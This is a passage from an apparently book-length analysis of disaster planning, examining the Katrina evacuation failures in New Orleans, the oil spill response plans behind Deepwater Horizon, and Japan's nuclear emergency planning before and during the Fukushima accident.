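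The weak point was the decision to order an evacuation. Mayor Ray Nagin urged people to leave on Saturday but did not order them to until Sunday morning, about 20 hours before landfall. The city had never issued a mandatory evacuation order and had no draft ready, so its staff spent nearly a day deciding whom to exempt. Officials also had a financial reason to hesitate. Newspapers reported that the mayor was asking lawyers whether the city would be liable for businesses' lost revenue, and an official in neighbouring St. Bernard Parish said that closing a refinery cost over a million dollars and restarting it another million.

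The House committee thought that an earlier evacuation order would have saved lives, and pointed to Plaquemines Parish, which issued one at 9 a.m. on Saturday and got more than 90% of its people out. But Plaquemines sticks out into the Gulf, so its residents need less persuading to leave. Most of Jefferson Parish never had a mandatory order, yet an estimated 70 to 80% of the parish's residents left. The delay probably mattered most to institutions. At least one nursing home could not find bus drivers by the time the order came.

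### Residents without cars

More than 70,000 people stayed in the city. Nobody knows how many of them would have taken a bus out, and Terry Ebbert, the city's director of homeland security, insisted that most had chosen to stay. A state official's estimate that 250,000 vehicles remained in New Orleans gives his view some support. But 10,000 to 15,000 people went to the Superdome, the city's football stadium, before the storm, and Ebbert said most of them got there by bus. Those riders were willing to leave home, and the buses took them only a few miles, to a building in the hurricane's path.

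The New Orleans transit authority owned 372 buses and employed 650 drivers, of whom about 100 volunteered for evacuation duty. With 40 people to a bus, those 100 drivers could have moved 4,000 people at a time and cleared the Superdome in four trips. The shortest way out of the danger area was 45 to 80 miles. If each round trip took six hours, clearing the Superdome would have taken a day. Moving all 100,000 residents without cars would have taken the same drivers 25 trips, or more than six days. The whole fleet, running day and night with every driver at work, could have moved them in about 42 hours. That is just inside the state's 50-hour timetable, but this estimate doesn't include delays from breakdowns or from contraflow, which closes the inbound lanes to returning buses.

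The people and vehicles on hand were therefore enough for the smaller job, and the transit authority offered to help on both Saturday and Sunday. Joseph Matthews, who ran the city's Office of Emergency Preparedness, turned down the help because he had nowhere to send the passengers.

Some officials had tried to fix this. Kevin Stephens, the city's health director, drafted agreements with Amtrak, the transit authority, the school board and two other Louisiana cities. Nobody outside city government saw any of the drafts except Amtrak's. In June 2005 Ebbert stopped work on them because hurricane season was starting and he wanted to settle what the city would do that year. The Red Cross was helping churches match members who had cars with those who did not, but the scheme still lacked meeting points and destinations.

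Johnny Bradberry, the state transportation secretary, had signed the April plan to "keep things moving", though he did not think his department should have the job it assigned. He told senators, "We have done nothing to fulfill this responsibility." The state office in charge of emergency planning never checked whether the department was doing the job.

The figure of 100 drivers is also relevant to the argument at Shoreham over whether bus drivers would report for duty. About 15% of drivers in New Orleans volunteered, and Nagin later testified that he had trouble finding drivers even for the 20 buses that went to the Superdome. The cases differ because the New Orleans transit authority asked for volunteers while the city was telling everyone else to leave. Still, planners should ask city bus drivers whether they would stay before assuming that they will.

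### After the levees broke

The search and rescue effort was the most successful part of the response to the flood. The Coast Guard reported rescuing more than 33,000 people and the Louisiana National Guard more than 25,000, and FEMA sent all 28 of its urban search and rescue teams. Crews used a method from the Pam workshops, in which boats and helicopters left people on the nearest dry ground and went back for more. Under the plan, other teams would then take them to three medical staging areas, two of which officials set up. But moving people there depended on ground transport, the part of the plan that was less than 10% done. At a highway junction known as the Cloverleaf, 6,000 to 7,000 people gathered with too little food and water.

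The city had opened the Superdome as a shelter from the storm, and it served that purpose. The building lost power on Monday, and its plumbing failed on Tuesday. By noon on Wednesday, about 23,000 people were inside in terrible heat. The House committee found that food and water never ran short there, because FEMA and the National Guard had stocked the building in advance. The Convention Center, which Nagin opened on Tuesday, had no supplies or police and was not in any plan. About 19,000 people ended up there, and most waited until Saturday to be evacuated.

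Federal supplies had reached the region but not always the people who needed them. One doctor at the Cloverleaf drove to Baton Rouge and took medical stores from the car park of the state emergency centre.

Getting buses into the city took days. *Post-Landfall Evacuation*, the Senate committee's chapter on this period, reports that Blanco asked FEMA's director, Michael Brown, for 500 buses on Monday. Brown agreed, but FEMA did not pass the request to the federal Department of Transportation until 1:45 a.m. on Wednesday, and someone at headquarters had cut it to 455 because 500 seemed excessive. Five hundred buses would have held 20,000 people, fewer than were in the Superdome alone. The first buses reached a staging area outside the city less than five hours after the order. On Sunday Patrick Rhode, Brown's acting deputy, had written that FEMA did not have the 72 hours it needed to arrange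 transport, but at least some buses could be brought in much faster than that.

Poor communications made the delay worse. FEMA's staff in the Superdome had trouble reaching their superiors in Baton Rouge. Before the storm, the transit authority had moved as many as 200 of the city's own buses to a wharf on high ground, where they escaped damage. The road there stayed open throughout, but city officials believed the fleet had flooded, and no one sent drivers until Thursday.

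### Hospitals and nursing homes

Louisiana left hospitals and nursing homes to write and carry out their own evacuation plans, as the House Select Committee noted, and New Orleans exempted hospitals and their patients from the mandatory evacuation order. The case for the exemption was that moving frail patients is dangerous, as the deaths during Ivan had shown, and most hurricanes miss, but it assumed that the hospitals would stay usable. The Pam planners had predicted that they wouldn't, and that generators would fail before anyone could move the patients, but had found no way to get patients out of a flooded hospital. At 5:30 on the morning of landfall, federal health staff noted by email that this part of the plan was still unfinished.

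Katrina incapacitated all but three hospitals in the New Orleans area. Thirty-five residents died in the flood at St. Rita's, a nursing home in St. Bernard Parish whose owners had decided not to evacuate.

### Which explanation fits

With its promise of transport, the city's published plan looks at first like a fantasy document. When the city asked Congress for money for fiscal year 2006, it wrote that even under the best existing conditions an evacuation "would leave 150,000 people in harm's way". Applicants for money have a reason to overstate their need, but state officials also expected 100,000 to 150,000 people to stay behind.

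It is harder to find anyone the plan persuaded. City officials discussed the gap openly, tried to fill it with church members' cars, and described it to state and federal colleagues a month before the storm. It was a paper plan but not an unworkable one, because with drivers, signed agreements and a destination, it could have moved many people. The destination was not hard to find. On Tuesday night Blanco told an official to find shelter for 25,000 people, and by Wednesday morning Texas had agreed to open the Houston Astrodome. Someone could have made that request in June, although Houston is about 350 miles away and a bus could have made only one trip there before the storm, perhaps two.

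Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran the Pam workshops, gave a more favorable account in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), her testimony to the Senate committee. She said that the planning helped save lives, even though it was incomplete, nobody had trained on it, and Katrina was its first test. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, blamed FEMA's delays and cuts, while state and local officials argued that they had used ideas from the exercise. The rescue work supports the officials' argument. But lack of time can't explain everything, because by July the participants knew that they needed 600 buses and where they were short of drivers.

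The House committee chose its title to express a different view, that officials had enough information and authority but failed to use them. Its preface speaks of "the life-and-death difference between theory and practice". The best evidence for this view came less than a month after Katrina, in September 2005, when FEMA sent more than 300 people to prepare for evacuation as Hurricane Rita approached the Gulf Coast. FEMA had the same legal powers as in August and no new national plan, but everyone had just watched Katrina. Willingness to act brought its own problems, though, as the rush to leave before Rita caused traffic jams that the Senate committee ranked with those of Ivan.

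Uncertainty about who was responsible made it easier not to act. The head of Louisiana's National Guard understood from the July workshop that FEMA would handle the evacuation after landfall. The FEMA official who discussed buses there said the agency would provide them if the state or city asked. Another FEMA official remembered state officials telling him not to worry about evacuation. Blanco did not ask for buses before the storm, and the federal government did not offer them.

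None of these explanations accounts for the flood. The Select Committee found that the levees were not built for the most severe hurricanes, but Katrina was weaker than that in New Orleans, which probably experienced only Category 2 winds, according to the White House report on the disaster. Engineers later established that some of the floodwalls had collapsed before the water reached the top. The House report cites a newspaper analysis which found that at least 588 of the bodies came from neighbourhoods that would have stayed largely dry if the levees had held. The same analysis found that the dead were roughly as wealthy, and as likely to be black, as the population at large. Many victims also had cars in the drive. The lack of buses was therefore probably not the main reason that people died.

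If the levees had held, the people in the Superdome would have walked home on Tuesday, and the city's transport plan would have seemed adequate for another year. Although the levee failure explains most of the deaths, it does not excuse the planners, who had assumed a flooded city in every scenario since 1999. Most of the survivors' suffering was due to the missing buses.

### Gustav, Ida and the federal role since

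In September 2005 President George W. Bush ordered a review of emergency plans in every major city. The White House report also recommended that federal officials evaluate the evacuation plans of all states and the 75 largest urban areas, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA clearer authority to send help before a state asks, and in 2008 the National Response Framework replaced the National Response Plan. Birkland's suspicion of lessons-learned reports would apply to much of this, but Louisiana got an early test.

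As Hurricane Gustav approached in August 2008, Nagin announced a mandatory evacuation about a day and a half before landfall, and the city refused to open the Superdome. Officials collected people without cars at arranged points, registered them and sent them north by bus and train. About 18,000 left this way, more than had gone to the Superdome before Katrina, and nearly two million people left southern Louisiana in all. The same mayor and city had now carried out the promise of 2005, which is strong evidence that it had always been workable. Conditions were easier in 2008, though, because the city had fewer residents and they all remembered Katrina. Gustav also left the levees standing, so nobody had to evacuate a flooded city.

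Hurricane Ida came ashore on 29 August 2021 with winds of 150 miles an hour. It had strengthened so quickly that Mayor LaToya Cantrell said there was no time for a mandatory evacuation of the area inside the levees. Contraflow, the best-rehearsed part of the city's planning, needed about three days' notice and was useless without it. Residents depended instead on the levee system, which the federal government had rebuilt for about $14.5 billion, and the levees held. The city lost all its power, and heat killed more people there than wind or water did. Sixteen years after Katrina, the care of nursing home residents still depended on plans written by the homes' owners. Elsewhere in Louisiana, the owner of seven homes moved more than 800 residents to a warehouse, where conditions were so bad that the state had to move them out again, and several died.

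The federal government has since begun to reduce its role. An executive order of March 2025 called for states and local governments to do more to prepare for disasters, and that summer President Trump said he wanted to wean states off FEMA. At the start of 2026, the agency had no Senate-confirmed head, and the council Trump had appointed to review its future had not published its recommendations. States that take over more of the planning will also have to pay for it, which Louisiana did not do in 2004. *Hurricane Katrina* finds that the state should have given more thought to covering the gaps in Pam's federal funding, one of which was only $15,000.

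## The Gulf of Mexico spill plans and Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Katrina, the same coast suffered another disaster for which there was an approved plan. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while finishing the Macondo well for BP, 49 miles off Louisiana in about 5,000 feet of water. Eleven workers died. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the well until 15 July.

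The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, required BP to have a spill plan. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's plan the year before the Deepwater Horizon spill.

### BP's worst case

BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), which covered the whole Gulf, put the worst case for an exploratory well at 250,000 barrels a day. BP's separate estimate for Macondo was 162,000. The well released about 62,000 barrels a day at first, much less than either estimate.

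BP listed skimmers that could supposedly recover 491,721 barrels a day, about eight times Macondo's daily release. The Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011) says that, at face value and in optimal conditions, skimmers and similar equipment alone should have been more than adequate.

BP's own figures gave reasons to doubt the plan. It listed temporary storage for 299,066 barrels. At the claimed rate, the skimmers would have filled that in under 15 hours, even if they picked up no water. Most of the storage, 237,500 barrels, exactly matched the amount of oil BP expected on the water after one day's flow. BP described its equipment as a response to "an initial spill", but a blown-out well keeps flowing. Aircraft spraying dispersant could treat at most about 14,500 barrels a day, less than 6% of the worst case.

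BP also used a government model to estimate where the oil would go. The model gave Plaquemines Parish in Louisiana a 21% chance of oil within 30 days, and no county in Mississippi, Alabama or Florida more than 1%. These odds were for a single spill, but the Macondo well leaked for 87 days, releasing fresh oil into new weather each day. Its oil reached the shores of all four states.

### How a pump rating becomes a recovery capacity

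The figure of 491,721 barrels came from a formula in the federal rules. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, one of the agencies that replaced MMS, describes the formula in its *Notice of Availability for GENWEST EDRC Study* (2014). A planner multiplies the manufacturer's hourly rating for a skimmer by 24 hours and takes 20% of the result. A committee agreed on the 20% in the early 1990s to allow for darkness, waves, debris and similar problems.

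Under this formula, a skimmer rated at 500 barrels an hour has an "effective daily recovery capacity" of 500 × 24 × 0.2, or 2,400 barrels. BP's total implies equipment with a combined rating of about 102,000 barrels an hour.

The formula takes off 80% but ignores how much oil the skimmer meets, so the official capacity is 2,400 barrels a day however thin or patchy the oil is. If this skimmer's vessel gathers oil through a boom 40 feet wide, travels at one knot and works 12 hours a day, it sweeps about 2.9 million square feet of sea. Where the oil is a tenth of an inch thick, the vessel would meet about 4,300 barrels, and the official capacity looks reasonable. But oil spreads quickly, and the bureau's consultants assumed that by the third day the thickest oil available would be a quarter as deep, which would reduce the amount to about 1,100 barrels. Reviewers from the National Academy of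 Sciences thought even this was optimistic because thick oil lies in patches. If the patches covered a tenth of the vessel's path, it would meet about 110 barrels. In the thin film that BP labelled "dark" in its plan, a day's work would yield about three barrels.

Macondo's oil was especially hard to skim because it rose through nearly a mile of water and had thinned and spread over a wide area by the time it reached the surface.

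### Five plans by one contractor

In June 2010 a House committee asked BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell for their Gulf spill plans. Its chairman reported in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010) that a Texas firm called the Response Group had written all five, and he called them "cookie cutter" plans. Representative Markey, who chaired the hearing, said the covers were different colours but 90% of the content was identical.

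Four of the plans discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Three listed a telephone number for Peter Lutz, a marine scientist who had died in 2005, according to SEJ's *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*. An Associated Press analysis, published in HeraldNet's *BP’s spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows*, found that BP's numbers for marine mammal rescue offices in Louisiana and Florida were out of service. HuffPost's *BP's Response Plan Was A Joke, Group Charges* quotes a campaign group suggesting that no regulator could have seriously examined BP's plan.

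The plans' instructions for a blowout were a more serious defect than the mention of walruses, which drew headlines but did not reduce the amount of oil collected. If the crew could not shut off the well, BP planned to "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips used the same words in their plans. Shell had a separate plan for regaining control of a well, but Waxman said it relied on methods that had just failed at Macondo.

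All five companies also relied on the same spill contractor and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi. The shared stock was too small, although sharing equipment is sensible if two companies are unlikely to have a blowout at once. At BP's planned ratio of one gallon of dispersant to 20 of oil, the stock at Kiln could treat about 10,500 barrels, or four hours of Macondo's initial flow.

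The other companies replied that their safety practices would have prevented the blowout. Even if they were right, safer drilling did not make their spill plans any better.

### Where the oil went

Responders at first greatly underestimated the leak. On 24 April the Coast Guard announced that 1,000 barrels a day were escaping. Four days later it raised the figure to 5,000, although government scientists had supplied a range of 5,000 to 10,000. The official estimate stayed at 5,000 for a month. In August government scientists concluded that the rate had started at 62,000 barrels a day and fallen to 53,000. They put the total at about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, and BOEM's *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A* repeats that figure. BP disputed it, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the total was 4 million barrels, of which BP had captured about 800,000 before they reached the sea.

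The government also revised its estimate of what happened to the oil. *Federal Interagency Group Issues Peer-Reviewed 'Oil Budget' Technical Documentation* (2010) raised the share dispersed by chemicals from 8% to 16%. The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* gives the other revised shares. BP captured 17% at the well, and responders burned 5% and skimmed 3%. Another 13% dispersed naturally, and 24% evaporated or dissolved. The remaining 22% included oil on beaches and in marshes, though the true share could have been between 11% and 30%.

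Skimmers collected three percent of the 4.9 million barrels spilled, or 147,000 barrels, which is about 1,700 a day. According to BP's plan, they could have collected all 147,000 in a little over seven hours. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a lot of the oil never reached the surface. But responders brought in far more equipment than BP had listed in its plan, and more than 6,000 vessels took part.

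During the spill, Clarke predicted that responders would recover less than 20% of the oil, his minimum for calling a response a success. Including the oil BP captured at the well, they recovered exactly 20%. But Clarke was writing about oil on open water, where recovery was far below 20%. He was less accurate in dismissing burning as trivial, because it removed more oil than skimming did.

### Why it took 87 days to close the well

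The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama created in May 2010, found that there was no proven way to stop a deepwater blowout quickly once the blowout preventer had failed. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on the seabed designed to seal the well. BP's exploration plan for the area had listed only one other remedy, a relief well, which takes months to drill.

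BP therefore had to design equipment while the oil was flowing. It lowered a steel box called a cofferdam over one of the leaks, but the box failed. It later pushed a tube into the broken riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig, and the tube collected only some of the oil. In late May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well to force the oil back down, but this also failed.

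The low estimates of the leak probably caused delays. For a top kill to work, the mud has to go in faster than the oil pushes it out, so engineers need to know how fast the oil is flowing. The National Commission thought the underestimates impeded planning for the top kill in particular. The underestimates also affected the use of dispersant at the seabed. Responders typically injected 8 to 10 gallons a minute, which suited a leak of about 6,200 barrels a day. At 60,000 barrels a day, they would have needed nearly 90 gallons a minute to keep the intended ratio of dispersant to oil, although the Environmental Protection Agency might not have allowed so much.

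On 12 July BP installed a capping stack, a set of valves that fits on top of a failed well, and closed it three days later. Engineers used a relief well to seal Macondo permanently in September.

If a capping stack had been ready and BP had closed it on day 21, the spill would have been about three-quarters smaller. This is a rough estimate, because crews first had to cut away the bent riser, and engineers worried that closing a damaged well might force oil out through the seabed. Still, no realistic number of extra skimmers could have achieved as much.

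Some improvised measures were less successful. Louisiana insisted on building sand barriers offshore, the most expensive measure of the response. Contractors had finished about 6% of them when BP capped the well, and estimates of the oil the barriers trapped barely exceed 1,000 barrels.

### Why the regulator approved the plan

The simplest explanation is that BP's plan met the rules. The plan claimed more response capacity than its worst-case spill required, and the Coast Guard later confirmed that it complied with government standards. Those standards did not require companies to explain how they would contain oil at the seabed or drill a relief well. MMS approved BP's estimates without asking for the data behind them.

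The National Commission blamed complacency in government and industry, and found that neither MMS nor the Coast Guard had the expertise to supervise the attempts to close the well. It recommended that the Department of the Interior, the parent of MMS, make sure that its plan reviewers were technically qualified and that other agencies also had to approve the plans. The Coast Guard did not routinely review offshore plans, and its own planning for the area was also weak, since the largest blowout in the government's plan for southeast Louisiana released 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day.

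BP's plan fits Clarke's idea of a fantasy document well, because BP needed it for permission to drill and could not have done what the plan promised. But its most misleading number, 491,721 barrels a day, came from the government's formula, and an honest planner at BP could have reached the same figure by applying the rules correctly.

Other parts of the response system worked better. Many of the people the Coast Guard reviewers interviewed said the command structure functioned as intended, and the reviewers wrote that the system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990. As at Valdez, planning was much better for ordinary spills than for a huge one.

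### Capping equipment and the rules since 2010

The oil industry's best answer to its critics is the equipment it built after Deepwater Horizon. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell founded the Marine Well Containment Company in 2010 to keep capping stacks ready for use, and a second group formed around Helix, an offshore contractor. In 2012 the regulator had Shell and the containment company take a stack into the Gulf and lower it onto a simulated wellhead under nearly 7,000 feet of water. This was a much better test than a tabletop exercise, but the simulated wellhead wasn't gushing oil and gas and had no wreckage on top of it.

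Soon after the spill, regulators told operators to demonstrate access to equipment that could contain a blowout. Well-control rules issued in 2016 made this access a formal requirement for deepwater drilling. The government loosened parts of the rules in 2019 and tightened some again in 2023.

The rules on skimmers have changed much less. In its guidance, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (2012) encouraged companies to plan for "a continuous high-rate spill" and said it would weigh recovery capacity along with other factors. It also developed a calculator that accounts for the oil's thickness and the width of the vessel's path. But as of February 2026, companies still had to multiply the manufacturer's rating by 24 hours and 20% under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculating response equipment effective daily recovery capacities*.

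Caplis, one of the bureau's own specialists, argues in *How Much is Enough* that this way of planning, which compares skimmer capacity with the size of a spill, gives the public "false hopes". He describes computer simulations of nine blowouts in which skimmers removed between 5% and 56% of the oil, and typically under 20%. The highest figures came from scenarios with consistently good weather. Adding skimmers helped, but usually less than using dispersants alongside them. These results broadly support Clarke's pessimism, though they suggest that recovery at sea can succeed in good conditions.

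After the Exxon Valdez, Congress and the regulators concentrated on the most obvious failure, the lack of equipment on hand. When Deepwater Horizon blew out twenty-one years later, there was an enormous amount of equipment, but most of it was the same kind as before. The National Commission found that Congress had never provided even half the research money the Oil Pollution Act authorized, and that the big oil companies had spent very little of their own. Some in the industry argued that research would have made no difference because no technology will ever collect more than a fraction of a large spill. The commission called this speculative, since nobody had seriously tried, and noted that several promising techniques appeared within months of the blowout.

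The Coast Guard reviewers found that better prevention had also made it harder to stay prepared. Few people in the service had ever worked on a large spill, and the decline in accidents had created the impression that it could manage with less money. The reviewers expected interest to fade again after Macondo, as it had after earlier disasters. Even then, a capping stack stored in a Texas warehouse would need continued funding for maintenance and exercises.

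## Nuclear emergency planning in Japan and the Fukushima accident

Eight months after BP closed the Macondo well, an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's north-eastern coast. The oil companies in the Gulf had claimed to be ready for an enormous spill, whereas Japan's nuclear companies and regulators had assured the public for decades that their plants were safe. Because of those assurances, they had made few serious preparations for a severe accident, one that badly damages a reactor's fuel.

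The Japanese call the belief that such an accident could not happen the "safety myth." Towns near the reactors had been told this for years, so a Japanese official who proposed a thorough evacuation plan would have contradicted that assurance. Alyeska, by contrast, had calmed Alaskans by promising to clean up a spill.

Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told a government inquiry that officials avoided the phrase "absolutely safe", but if anyone asked whether a plant was safe, they replied that of course it was (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*). He said that even supporters of nuclear power complained when officials mentioned a remaining risk. Atsuyuki Suzuki, a former chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), which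 advised the government, told the inquiry that it took at least ten years to win a community's consent to a reactor. Technology improved in the meantime, but adopting the improvements could mean changing the explanation that residents had already accepted.

### What the planners left out

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and most of the cooling equipment needs electricity. If the outside power lines and the backup generators both fail, the plant suffers a station blackout. The NSC's design guide of 1990 allowed designers to ignore a long blackout, on the grounds that crews would soon repair the lines or the generators. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) adds that regulators told the companies a blackout was too unlikely to consider, and then asked them to write the justification.

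Measures against severe accidents were voluntary. The companies planned for causes inside the plant, such as operator error, but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Their equipment for severe accidents could be weaker than the equipment for normal operation, so an earthquake strong enough to cause an accident might also destroy the equipment needed to respond to it.

Toshio Fujishiro, an expert who had advised the NSC, told the Investigation Committee that protecting plants against earthquakes rightly came first, because emergency measures cannot make up for bad plant design. These priorities were sensible, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, had not done the earthquake work either. It had postponed the deadline for its earthquake safety review from June 2009 to January 2016, and had reinforced none of the three oldest reactors.

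Japan's officials knew that other countries' emergency planning went further than their own. In 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was drafting a guide that covered severe accidents caused by fires, floods and earthquakes, and a Japanese panel noted that Japan covered only internal causes. Japan sent the IAEA comments on other points, let the guide pass and did not change its own practice, which looks like decoupling on an international scale.

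After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States ordered reactor owners to prepare for losing large parts of a plant to explosions or fire. Officials from NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, learned something of these preparations on visits in 2006 and 2008, the second time on condition that they took no notes. They treated them as a precaution against terrorism, which seemed a smaller danger in Japan. The NISA director responsible for severe-accident measures later said he had thought only of adapting equipment already on site and had not considered bringing in pumps from elsewhere. Within the first two days of the accident, he understood the value of doing so.

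### The sleeping baby

Under the NSC's guidelines, local governments planned for emergencies within 8 to 10 kilometres of a reactor. To set this distance, the NSC assumed that all the noble gases and half the iodine in the fuel had escaped into the containment vessel, the steel shell around the reactor, and calculated how much would leak out. It considered this release larger than any that a real accident could cause.

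In March 2006 the NSC began to revise the guidelines to match new IAEA standards, which included a zone of up to 5 kilometres that everyone would leave immediately in an accident. NISA asked it to stop. The Japan Times' *NISA iced safer nuke evacuation zones* (2012) quotes emails in which NISA argued that wider zones "could cause social unrest and increase popular anxiety". According to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NISA boss opposed widening nuke plant emergency response zones*, Kenkichi Hirose, then head of NISA, asked the NSC's commissioners over lunch, "Why do you want to rock a sleeping baby?" One of his senior officials had just told him that Japan's arrangements were far behind international standards.

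Hirose worried about relations with the host towns, whose help NISA would need in an emergency. Suffolk County had shown at Shoreham that this concern was reasonable, but Hirose proposed to keep the towns' goodwill by leaving them unprepared. The NSC feared that residents' alarm would spread to a project for using plutonium fuel, and it left the zones unchanged. When it took up the international standards again in December 2010, the power companies objected, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Electric companies opposed stronger anti-disaster measures at nuclear plants* (2012).

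### The tsunami estimate of 2008

In July 2002 a government panel on earthquake research warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. Four years later, regulators and power companies discussed what a 14-metre tsunami would do to Fukushima Daiichi. The Japan Times reported in *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) that they recognized seawater could enter the turbine buildings and disable the power equipment.

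In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the 2002 warning to calculate that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. Sakae Muto, a senior manager, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question instead of ordering new defences. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

This decision is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 warning, and few expected an earthquake as large as the one that came. TEPCO estimated that the chance of a tsunami exceeding the plant's design limit was roughly one in 10,000 a year, or about 0.4% over 40 years. Japanese courts acquitted Muto and other executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court made the last acquittals final in March 2025. That June, the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former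 executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen.

TEPCO could have taken cheaper measures than building a huge sea wall, without waiting for seismologists to agree. It could have put watertight doors on the generator rooms or kept spare batteries on higher ground. The 2006 discussion had already identified flooding of the turbine buildings as the danger, so this suggestion does not depend on hindsight.

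### Five days in March

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on Friday 11 March 2011 and cut off the plant's outside power. The emergency generators started, but about fifty minutes later the tsunami flooded most of them, along with batteries and switchgear. Reactors 1, 2 and 4 lost all power. Reactor 3 still had battery power until early Sunday.

Without electricity, the operators lost the lights in the control rooms and most of their instruments. TEPCO's manual for severe accidents assumed that they could still read the instruments. Some workers took batteries out of cars to run the gauges. To keep a containment vessel from bursting, the operators had to release radioactive steam from it through a series of valves. Parts of the diagrams they needed were missing, and they worked by torchlight as the radiation rose.

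By law, the government's response began with a declaration of emergency by the prime minister, Naoto Kan. TEPCO reported at 4:45 p.m. that the plant met the conditions for one. Kan questioned officials who could not explain the situation, left for a meeting of party leaders, and issued the declaration at 7:03 p.m. According to TEPCO's later analysis, fuel damage in reactor 1 had begun about 15 minutes earlier. According to the National Diet of Japan's commission, nobody had properly explained to Kan that the declaration had to come before the rest of the response.

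The government's manual assigned the local response to an off-site centre about 5 kilometres from the plant. The earthquake knocked out the centre's power and communications. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and on 15 March the staff abandoned it for Fukushima city, about 60 kilometres away. By then explosions had wrecked three reactor buildings, and the containment of reactor 2 was leaking. Kan's office took over the decisions on evacuation.

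Fukushima Prefecture had planned for a nuclear accident and for an earthquake, but not for both at once. An earthquake in Niigata in 2007 had already shown that planners should consider the two together. NISA referred the question to the government's disaster council three days before the tsunami. After the earthquake and tsunami, only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked, and its monitoring vehicle had no fuel.

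### Moving 150,000 people

The prefecture ordered everyone within 2 kilometres of the plant to leave on Friday evening, and the government extended the order to 3 kilometres half an hour later. The government extended it again on Saturday, to 10 kilometres before dawn and to 20 kilometres that evening. On Tuesday it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. They did so for ten days, until it advised them to leave voluntarily.

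When the 3-kilometre evacuation order came, only about 20% of people in the host town knew there had been an accident. The National Diet of Japan's commission surveyed evacuated households and received 10,633 replies. Fewer than 15% of respondents had ever had evacuation training for a nuclear accident. In the towns nearest the two Fukushima plants, more than 70% had moved at least four times. Many had packed for only a few days. About half the residents of the town of Namie first went to places with high radiation levels.

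Japan had a computer system, called SPEEDI, that used data on emissions from a damaged reactor to forecast where the wind would carry a radioactive release. Officials had used it in annual drills, but the blackout cut off the emissions data. Operators could still run it with an assumed release of one unit an hour, which gave the direction of the plume but not the dose. Nobody used these forecasts to guide the evacuation, and the government first published SPEEDI results on 23 March.

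The two Japanese inquiries disagree about how much harm this did. The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) concludes that the forecasts could have helped towns choose a better time or direction to leave. The National Diet of Japan's commission thought that without emissions data, the system was too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones. Both could be right, since a family deciding which way to drive needs less precision than a government drawing a boundary. But the wind changed repeatedly and nobody could predict when a reactor would release its next plume, so a forecast might have sent people the wrong way.

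Hospital and nursing home patients suffered most in the evacuation. Facilities within 20 kilometres of the plant struggled to find vehicles and places to take them, and 60 of their patients died that month from complications related to the evacuation. Futaba Hospital, less than 5 kilometres from the plant, had many bedridden patients, who waited for days because of poor coordination in the prefecture's emergency centre. Soldiers then took one group on a journey of about ten hours to a school gymnasium. Planners had also placed the hospitals for treating radiation injuries close to the reactor, and four of the six ended up inside the evacuation area.

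### What the investigators blamed

The commission appointed by the National Diet, Japan's parliament, gave the harshest verdict. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between TEPCO and regulators whom the industry had effectively captured. The government's Investigation Committee said companies and officials shared a "myth of safety" that had left them unable to imagine that a crisis could really happen. The committee criticized many decisions made during the accident but found the government's earlier planning for tsunamis off Fukushima reasonable to some extent, given how administrations work.

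The IAEA's report on the Fukushima accident drew on some 180 experts from 42 countries. It found that plant operators accepted the assumption that a major nuclear accident was "simply unthinkable" and that neither regulators nor the government challenged it, according to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was 'Simply Unthinkable', Says IAEA Fukushima Report*.

All three agree that Japan was unprepared, but a captured regulator and a sincere belief call for different remedies. The events of 2006 support the parliamentary commission's explanation. NISA's officials argued that wider zones would frighten people, whereas officials who thought a severe accident impossible might have called the zones a waste of money. This suggests that some of them were protecting the public's belief in nuclear safety more than they shared it. Clarke argues that planners who write fantasy documents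 are usually sincere, but at least some of the Japanese officials seem not to have been.

In his preface to the parliamentary commission's report, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan", rooted in "reflexive obedience" and reluctance to question authority. He wrote that other Japanese in the same positions might well have done the same. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, objected that this excused the people responsible. In its conclusions, the commission itself pointed to organizations and regulation instead.

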